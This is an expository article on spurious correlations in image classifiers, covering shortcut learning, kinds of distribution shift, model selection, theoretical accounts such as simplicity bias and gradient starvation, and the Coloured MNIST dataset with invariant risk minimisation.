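# Spurious correlations and model selection under distribution shift

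## Spurious cues, shifted data and the choice of a model

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels that people gave to a large set of example photographs. The procedure measures only whether the outputs match the labels, not how the network produces them. Since most photographs of cows also show grass, a network can label most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it will then mislabel cows that are standing somewhere else. Researchers call the link between grass and the label "cow" a spurious correlation.

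Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two seaside photographs, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", and only one list included the broader label "mammal". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, described a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels using pictures where most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts. The network can reach a low error by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then mislabels an easy picture of a cow on sand.

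### Spurious and core cues

Grass is the wrong thing to detect because its correlation with the label varies from place to place. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two collections of photographs, each from a different country, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The shape of a cow is the same in both. Each collection is an environment (many papers say "domain"), meaning a source of data with its own distribution. A hospital or a single camera can also be an environment.

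A spurious cue *a* is a property of the input that predicts the label *y* in the training data through a relation that can change in another environment, so P(*y* | *a*) can differ between environments. A core cue *c* is a property whose relation to the label holds in every environment of interest, so P(*y* | *c*) is the same in all of them. Whether a cue is spurious or core therefore depends on where the classifier will be used. For example, a cow classifier used only on dairy farms in one valley may lose no accuracy by relying on grass.

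Statisticians, by contrast, call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. For example, the range of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. This correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable enough to use for prediction, so it would count as a core cue under the definition above. Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not one a human would use, or does social harm. The definition by stability covers only failure on new data, so a stable cue can still be objectionable on the other grounds.

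Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group failures that different fields had described separately. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or different conditions. Older names include "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *The Clever Hans Mirage*). Psychologists who study animals call this unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues give the example of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

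Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the labels. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also fit any number of further pictures with the same layout. Which rule a network learns depends partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position in this way.

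Spurious cues remain a concern even with larger models and datasets. In *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models can match two photographs of the same individual animal, both with full photographs and with parts blanked out. On Saimaa seals, the general-purpose image model DINOv3 found the right individual for 46.6% of the full photographs, for 24.4% when only the seal was visible, and for 39.1% when only the background or the seal's outline remained. Random guessing would give 0.7%. On a set of striped animals, the same model scored 82.1% with the full image and 3.2% without the animal, so the effect of removing the animal varies widely with the data. The masked test shows that the background holds usable information, but it is weaker evidence about what the model uses when the whole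 photograph is available.

Similar caution applies to CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal on common backgrounds and on uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that links images to text, scores 83.5% on the common backgrounds and 68.0% on the uncommon ones. When the input is reduced to the foreground, the scores are 81.6% and 68.4%. Most of the gap therefore remains without the background, which fits the objection in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) that background cues alone cannot explain it. The animals in the uncommon settings may themselves be harder to recognise.

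### Training, checking and copying a network

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For each training example a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *n* for the number of examples, and ℓ for the loss on input *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ. The formula does not distinguish core cues from spurious ones. It averages the loss over all examples, so a rare kind of example, such as a cow on sand, contributes little.

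Before training, a developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the strength of any penalty on large weights. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. During training, the developer saves copies of the network, called checkpoints. Each combination of hyperparameters, seed and checkpoint is a separate candidate model, and a project may produce hundreds. The developer chooses among them by comparing their accuracy on a validation set, a portion of the data kept out of training, and then measures the chosen model's accuracy on a test set that was not used to choose it.

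The training, validation and test sets usually come from one random split of one collection. Accuracy on the test set then estimates in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new data from the training distribution. It does not estimate out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling discards useful information. The MNIST set of handwritten digits comes from data that different writers produced under different conditions. Shuffling mixes the writers together, so nobody can then check which patterns hold for all of them.

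We can think of a network as two parts. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called the representation. Each number is a feature that may respond to something like fur, horns or greenness. The last layer is a linear classifier. For each label, it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the label with the highest total. A feature can be in the representation but have almost no effect on the answer if the last layer gives it a weight near zero.

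Networks can also learn from other networks through distillation, in which a student network trains on a teacher's outputs. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the standard form of the method. A classifier gives every label a probability, and the small probabilities are informative. A teacher may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. To give such differences more influence on training, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores *z* by a "temperature" *T* before turning them into probabilities, *q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*). A higher *T* makes the probabilities more even. In one experiment, they removed every 3 from the digits used to train the student. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they used that test set to correct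 a single offset for the digit.

The teacher can also be the average of several networks. With ten speech-recognition networks as the teacher, one student kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging. Distillation might therefore be a way to merge what separate networks have learned. But like ERM, it can fail to separate cues that always occur together in the training data. If every training picture of a cow shows grass, a student that relies on grass may be able to match a teacher that relies on shape.

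### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution of labelled data combines P(*x*), how likely each input is, and P(*y* | *x*), how likely each label is for a given input. In covariate shift, only P(*x*) changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them, where the inputs look different but are labelled in the same way. In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) itself changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case of a two-label task in which every label probability *p* becomes 1 − *p*, so a model that was right is now wrong on the same inputs. It also lists label shift, a change in how common each label is, and sub-population shift, in which the same kinds of example occur in new proportions.

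*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) keeps the division into covariate and concept shift, but shows that the usual measure of a change in P(*y* | *x*) is ill-defined when some inputs occur in only one of the two distributions, as cartoons do in the example above.

A change in a spurious cue can count as a shift in the inputs or in their relation to the labels, depending on what is taken as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, moving cows to the beach changes only the proportions of different photographs, not how they are labelled. But a classifier that responds to the background alone depends on P(*y* | background), which has changed. *OoD-Bench* (2021) therefore separates diversity shift, where some kinds of input appear in one environment and not the other, from correlation shift, where the same kinds appear in both but with a different relation to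 the label. *DecAug* (2020) illustrates diversity shift with PACS, a benchmark that spans visual styles such as photographs and cartoons, and correlation shift with Coloured MNIST, in which the digits' colours correlate with their labels.

Correlation shift can do more damage. A model that depends on a cue tends towards guessing when the cue is missing or unfamiliar, but if the cue is still clear and now accompanies the opposite label, the model is confidently wrong and its accuracy can drop far below chance.

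Natural data tend to mix the two. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at the same cameras and from nine new ones. The error was 19.06% at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. When they cropped each picture to the animal, both errors fell by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, which suggests that the surroundings contributed to the errors. The error at the new cameras was still more than twice that at the old ones. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences.

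### A classifier that reads only the background

Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs has 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass, so that the background matches the label in 95% of them. One classifier uses only the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Another uses the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on either background.

A group is the set of all examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious cue, so there are four groups here. Average accuracy is the accuracy over all the photographs, which equals the mean of the group accuracies weighted by group size. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. The background classifier gets every cow on grass and every camel on sand right, and every other photograph wrong.

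| Background and label agree in | Background classifier, average | Background classifier, worst group | Shape classifier, average | Shape classifier, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of images | 95% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% of images (balanced) | 50% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% of images (reversed) | 5% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The background classifier is the same in every row. Its answers are as informative at 5% accuracy as at 95%, since anyone who knew of the reversal could flip them. Worst-group accuracy stays at 0% throughout because it does not depend on the proportions of the groups, which makes it an appealing measure. However, someone must know what the spurious cue is and record it for each image, and an estimate from 25 photographs changes by four percentage points with each additional error.

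In practice, the gaps are smaller but can still be large. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark, which shows birds on land and water backgrounds, and also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. A network trained with ERM to classify hair colour in CelebA reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men, the smallest group, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits.

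### The selection problem

A selection rule is the procedure that picks one model from the candidates. The usual rule picks the model with the highest validation accuracy on familiar data, so it would choose the background classifier (95%) over the shape classifier (90%). If the shape classifier improved to 95%, average accuracy would give no reason to prefer either. The 50 photographs in which background and animal disagree could show which to choose, but only if someone had marked them. The star and moon images of Geirhos and colleagues included no such pictures.

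*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models can behave very differently when used elsewhere. The paper's examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, the prediction of clinical risk from health records, and medical genomics. In the invented case, if the shape classifier is improved to 95%, it scores the same as the background classifier on familiar photographs. When the relation between background and label is reversed, the shape classifier still scores 95%, while the background classifier scores 5%.

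*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes three selection rules for data that come from several environments. Pooled validation sets aside some examples from every training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on all of them together. Leave-one-environment-out validation withholds one training environment, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one withheld, then repeats this for each environment and averages the results. Oracle selection uses labelled examples from the test distribution. A user who does not yet know where the model will run has no such examples, and a user who has them could train on them. In each experiment, Beery and colleagues saved two checkpoints, one chosen by validation accuracy at the familiar cameras and the other by accuracy at a single new camera reserved for this purpose. They could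 choose the second only because people had already labelled the new camera's pictures.

The missing data matter less if out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy across many models, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Choosing the most accurate model on familiar data is then a sensible rule even for unfamiliar data. With the two invented classifiers, however, that rule leads to the wrong choice whenever background and label agree in fewer than 90% of the new images.

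## Theory of why training favours the easier cue

Many different settings of a large network's weights can fit the same training set, and the training procedure, rather than the ERM formula, determines which one the network reaches. Developers train almost all networks by gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them a short step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Theorists have looked for simple networks in which they can prove that this procedure leads to the spurious cue, even when the core cue would suffice.

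### Two cues and one layer

Logistic regression is a network with only the last layer. With two labels, it predicts +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 if the sum is negative. Suppose it has two inputs, a core cue and a spurious cue. The core cue equals the label *y*, which is +1 or −1. The spurious cue equals 2*y* in 95% of the training examples (the majority) and −2*y* in the other 5% (the minority). *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses tasks of this form.

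The margin *m* of an example is the total multiplied by *y*, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. If the core weight is *u* and the spurious weight is *v*, the margin is *u* + 2*v* for the majority and *u* − 2*v* for the minority. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

step size × average of *r*(*m*) · *y* · *x*, where *r*(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^*m*)

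Here *x* are the inputs, and *r*(*m*) is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. Examples it already gets right with confidence have little effect on the next training step.

When both weights are zero, *r* is 0.5 for every example. With a step size of 1, the core weight moves by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the spurious weight by 0.5 × (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2) = 0.9. The minority margin is then 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.3, so the classifier gets every minority example wrong. This result depends on the size of the spurious cue as well as its reliability. If the cue took the values ±1 instead of ±2, the spurious weight would move by only 0.45, and the classifier would get the minority right from the first step.

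| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 2.61 | −1.36 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.07 | 3.42 | −0.86 |
| 22 | 1.94 | 0.95 | 3.83 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 0.74 | 9.85 | 6.90 |

After ten steps, average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. The minority margin first becomes positive after 22 steps, but the spurious weight settles near 0.74 rather than falling to zero. At that value, the gradient from the many majority examples, which the model classifies confidently, balances the gradient from the few minority examples, which it classifies less confidently.

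The maximum-margin classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. In this example it gives the spurious cue no weight, because any such weight helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other. Gradient descent approaches this solution, but only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the spurious cue still contributes 18% as much to the total as the core cue, and after a million steps it still contributes 11% as much.

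### Statistical and geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this slow decay the effect of a statistical skew because it comes from the numbers of majority and minority examples. They prove it for linear classifiers trained with the exponential loss, which is closely related to the logistic loss. The ratio of the spurious cue's contribution to the core cue's shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. This ratio also includes a factor that is zero when the spurious cue agrees with the label half the time and grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. Their tasks are deliberately easy. The core cue predicts the label perfectly, a linear boundary is enough to use it, and the spurious cue takes only two values. The failure therefore cannot be due to a lack of information in the core cue.

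To look for the same effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with a spurious cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they don't change the maximum-margin solution. But networks trained on the ten-to-one set relied more on the spurious cue than networks trained on the balanced set. This held for a small network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet, a standard deep convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

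With real images, even the maximum-margin solution can use the spurious cue. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more training images by a fixed margin. They take this as given and do not derive it. Let *W*_all be the smallest size of core weights that separates all the training examples by a margin of 1, and *W*_min the smallest size that does so for the minority alone. Since the minority has far fewer examples, *W*_min is much smaller. The cheapest way to fit everything is then to handle the majority with the spurious cue and add small core weights for the minority. They call the gap between the two sizes a geometric skew. For a spurious cue with values ±1, they prove that

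1 − 2√(*W*_min/*W*_all) ≤ spurious weight ≤ *W*_all/*W*_min − 1

If *W*_min is less than a sixteenth of *W*_all, the spurious weight exceeds 0.5. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by more than 1, which is enough to misclassify the examples closest to the boundary. In the two-cue example, *W*_min equals *W*_all, so there is statistical skew but no geometric skew.

### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

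The preference for small weights is also relevant to network size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared networks of different widths on the CelebA hair-colour task. They weighted the loss so that all four groups counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images. Wide networks, which fitted every training image, had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. Under plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, so the harm from size appears only when a developer reweights the groups to protect the minority.

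Their explanation is that a large model can memorise individual examples through incidental details, and that gradient descent favours solutions that memorise few. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, the background classifier is wrong on 50 and the shape classifier on 100. To fit all of them, a model has to memorise 50 if it relies on the background and 100 if it relies on shape. A small model cannot memorise, so when minority examples count heavily in the loss, relying on the background leads to a high loss.

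Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many extra noise inputs, which let it memorise training examples. The squared norm of the weights needed to fit the training data grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses only the spurious cue, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses only the core cue. When the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and the core cue is much noisier than the spurious one, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of some group. Without the noise inputs, the reweighted classifier can keep its worst-group error below a quarter.

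Reweighting has no effect in the large model because the maximum-margin solution is the same whatever factors multiply the losses, but discarding majority examples does change that solution. Suppose we keep 25 photographs from each of the four groups of cows and camels. The background classifier is wrong on 50 of the 100 photographs and the shape classifier on 10, so a model that relies on shape now has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues did this on CelebA, keeping 3.4% of the training data. A large network then reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the data.

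In the paper's simulations, larger models also did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced or the spurious cue was noisy enough, so size is not harmful in itself. The paper also cites work in which larger models perform better under other kinds of shift.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-cue example, the first step cuts *r* for the majority from 0.50 to 0.09, so the second step adds only 0.13 to the core weight. Without the spurious cue, it would have added 0.38. The classifier already gets most examples right using the spurious cue, so those examples now do little to increase the core weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this kind of effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

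Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally define when one feature starves another. A feature's strength measures how strongly it figures in the training data as the network represents them. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. They prove that this happens in a two-label task when the two features overlap in the examples and feature 1 is stronger. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights throughout training, a simplification called the neural tangent kernel regime. Features hardly change in that regime, so the result concerns how the network uses the features it had at the start.

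One experiment illustrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane that form interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the crescents, so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

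As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This stops the network from driving the loss on easy examples towards zero by becoming ever more confident, so those examples keep contributing to the gradient. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that it alone caused the gain, because for this task they used a modified penalty with four separately tuned settings.

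### Simplicity bias

The two cues in the worked example are equally easy to use, since each needs only one weight. In photographs, the cues differ in complexity. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple cue that fails only on polar bears, while shape is more reliable but needs a more complicated rule. They define a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the highest accuracy possible with that cue. A cue needs one piece if a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

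Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and *d* inputs, in which only the first layer trains. One input is a linear cue, another is a three-band cue, and the rest are noise. Either cue alone predicts the label perfectly. After a fixed number of steps, the network makes almost no errors on new data, and its weights on the linear cue are about √*d* times as large as those on the banded cue, which have barely moved from their random starting values. The network trains on the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. The linear cue alone brings the margins to about 1, so little gradient remains for the banded cue, much as in gradient starvation.

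Shah and colleagues extended the finding to deeper networks in experiments. To test whether a network relied on a cue, they shuffled the cue's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. With one linear cue and 249 five-band cues, shuffling all 249 had no effect on how well a network separated the classes, but shuffling the linear cue reduced its performance to chance. They also stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard deep networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

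The bias persisted when the simple cue was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear cue allowed at most 95% accuracy and each seven-band cue allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% and relied only on the linear cue, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear cue, the same networks reached 100%. Here, relying on the spurious cue lowers accuracy on familiar data too, but selecting models by that accuracy would not help, because none of the candidates uses the better cue.

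### A network that has to learn XOR

The theorem of Shah and colleagues covers only early training, and that of Pezeshki and colleagues assumes that the features stay almost fixed. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network further into training, with both layers being trained. Each of the *d* inputs is +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two of them, *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂, so it is +1 when the two differ. Neither input is informative alone, which makes the core cue quadratic. The spurious cue is a third input, *x*₃, which equals the label except in a minority fraction λ of examples. The other inputs are noise.

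Training begins with a very short phase in which each neuron's weight on *x*₃ takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. The weight on *x*₃ then grows exponentially. The growth of each neuron's XOR component also compounds, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*. By the end of this period, the network's answer is *x*₃ on almost all inputs, although nothing has yet suppressed the core signal.

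Growth of the XOR component is suppressed in the next phase, which takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have large positive margins, and minority examples have equally large negative ones. This multiplies the XOR component's growth by about e^(−γ), where γ, the average size of the margins, keeps rising. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens with roughly the number of examples that is enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR without a spurious cue.

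Unlike the proof that the network learns the spurious cue first, the proof of suppression requires the minority share to shrink to zero faster than 1/log *d*. If λ stays fixed, the minority examples eventually push the weight on *x*₃ back down, and the core signal can recover. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and the network then classified both groups correctly, though it kept the spurious cue in separate neurons.

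For this case, LaBonte and Muthukumar give only an idealised one-neuron calculation. With a minority fraction λ, the core signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ) until it overtakes the spurious one. The rate is about 0.40 for a minority of 10% and 0.09 for a minority of 1%, so the smaller minority delays the crossing more than fourfold. The calculation broadly agrees with the simulations, but it does not establish when a full network recovers.

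### Failure without a spurious correlation

A network can also fail because of background features that are unrelated to the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) study data in which core features predict the label perfectly and background features are independent of it, but the background features are positive in the training data and negative in the test data. They prove that a two-layer network trained by SGD does well on new data from the training distribution and fails on the shifted data.

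The cause is that neurons switch on and off. When a neuron is active mostly for cows, each update made while it is active adds some of the whole picture, including the background, to its weights. Pictures of camels with the same background would cancel the background part, but the neuron is mostly off when they appear. The background therefore accumulates in the weights, and when the background's sign changes, the neuron responds less to cows. In a linear network, which has no such switch, the background contributions from the two classes cancel, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise. The background is not a spurious cue by the definition used here, because it carries no information about the label in any environment.

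Zhang and colleagues also argue that spurious correlations explain less of the failure on real data than researchers assume. They trained student networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP and other robust pretrained models, then fitted a linear classifier on top of both student and teacher. The students came close to their teachers on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. Zhang and colleagues reason that any spurious correlations in the teacher's representation should affect student and teacher alike. But a student may match its teacher by using a spurious cue, so the experiment shows only that a good target representation is not enough to close the gap. It does not establish how much of the shortfall is due to contamination.

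An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. They tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no link between tint and label. When every test picture was green, a ResNet lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. They trace the loss to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels, which a person would not see in the pictures.

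### The effect of the learning rate

Most of the proofs assume small steps, but Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, find that the learning rate has a large effect on how much a network relies on a spurious cue. Higher rates gave more robust networks across several architectures and optimisers. The datasets included the stars and moons dataset of Geirhos and colleagues, Waterbirds and CelebA. In the datasets they constructed, 2.5% to 10% of training examples contradicted the spurious cue.

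They attribute the effect to confident errors on those contradicting examples. The two-cue example shows why such errors could matter. After a first step of size 0.1, minority examples supply 6% of the next change in the core weight. That share rises to 31% after a step of size 1 and 98% after a step of size 3, because the model is already confidently right on the majority and confidently wrong on the minority. In logistic regression this changes only the path, since small steps eventually lead to the same solution. In a deep network, an early difference may affect which features form at all.

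This seems to conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, who found that none of the learning rates they tried removed the simplicity bias. The difference may come from their data, in which the noisy cue was uninformative in some examples but never clearly pointed to the wrong label. Relying on it therefore produced few confident errors for a high learning rate to amplify.

### From the theorems to trained networks

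The proofs show that networks can use spurious cues even when the core cue is strong enough and there is enough data to learn it. Their results differ on what happens to the core cue. The network studied by Shah and colleagues barely learns it, logistic regression ends up giving it the larger weight, and in the XOR network the outcome depends on the size of the minority. This matters in practice because retraining only the last layer can help only if the representation contains the core cue.

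The theory of which cue a network learns first also helps in deciding how long to run the first stage of Just Train Twice. This method trains a network briefly, treats its errors as likely minority examples, and gives them more weight in a second training run. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the first run must last at least until the spurious cue dominates, or its errors will not identify the minority examples.

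However, none of these theorems covers how training changes the features of a network pretrained on other data. Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining on more diverse data as the most effective known way to improve accuracy under distribution shift, so this is a large omission. A pretrained network may already have a feature for the shape of a bird, in which case shape need not be the harder cue to learn.

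The theorists also decide in advance which cue is easy. Shah and colleagues can measure simplicity in their own data by counting the pieces of a decision boundary, but for photographs they only hypothesise that spurious cues are simpler. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues say that researchers rely on partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that it is still unclear what makes a feature of natural data easy or hard to learn. It also proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious cue and the loss on familiar test data, so in that setting a model can predict familiar data better by using the cue.

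## Experiments with constructed colours: Coloured MNIST and invariance penalties

In photographs, nobody knows exactly how well each cue predicts the label, so a drop in accuracy can have several explanations. Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST, a dataset in which they set the reliability of both cues, digit shape and colour. They made colour, the spurious cue, the better predictor of the training labels, so a classifier that ignores it has to lose accuracy on data like the training set. In most of the theorems on gradient descent, by contrast, the core cue was sufficient to predict the label, but training neglected it.

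### Building the dataset

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the greyscale digits of MNIST into a task with two labels. They prepared each image in three steps:

1. Assign a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with probability *p*.

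Only *p* differs between environments. It is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The agreement between colour and label therefore varies, but the digit's shape agrees with the final label in 75% of images in every environment, which makes shape the core cue.

| Rule | Training, *p* = 0.1 | Training, *p* = 0.2 | Both training environments | Test, *p* = 0.9 |
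|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Combining shape with colour would not make a classifier more accurate in the training environments than using colour alone. The log-odds of a label are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other label. Given the final label, errors in shape and colour are independent, so the log-odds from the two cues add up. Shape contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in favour of the label it suggests, and colour contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 over the two training environments together. If the cues agree, the total is 2.83 and their shared label is right 94% of the time. If they disagree, the total favours the label suggested by colour by 0.64, and that label is right 65% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore follows colour on every image and is right 85% of the time.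 This would still be the best rule if the classifier knew which training environment an image came from, because colour would contribute ln 9 = 2.20 in one and ln 4 = 1.39 in the other, both more than the 1.10 from shape.

Using shape as well as colour does improve the classifier's predicted probabilities. It lowers the minimum average logistic loss from 0.42 to 0.35, so ERM somewhat favours learning shape. But a network that uses colour is 85% accurate on held-out images from the training environments whether or not it also uses shape, and pooled validation would reject a network that used shape alone.

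### Invariant risk minimisation

The two training environments together reveal which cue is unstable. A red digit has the label 1 about 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, whereas a digit from 5 to 9 has that label 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with the dataset, looks for a representation on which the same last layer is the best one in every training environment. In symbols:

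minimise over Φ and *w*: Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ)

subject to: for every environment *e*, no other last layer gives a lower *R*ᵉ on top of Φ than *w* does

Here Φ is the representation, *w* is the last layer, *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then *w*. The problem has two levels because checking the condition for a single Φ requires finding the best last layer in each environment. A representation that contains colour fails the condition because the best weight on colour depends on the environment.

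Solving a problem inside a problem is impractical for a deep network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ produce the final score, fixed the last layer at the number 1, and replaced the condition with a penalty. They called this version IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇*R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to *w* at *w* = 1

The first term is the ordinary loss. The gradient in the second term is the rate at which the loss in environment *e* would change if we multiplied all the network's scores by a number slightly above 1. It is zero when the overall confidence of the scores is right for that environment. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

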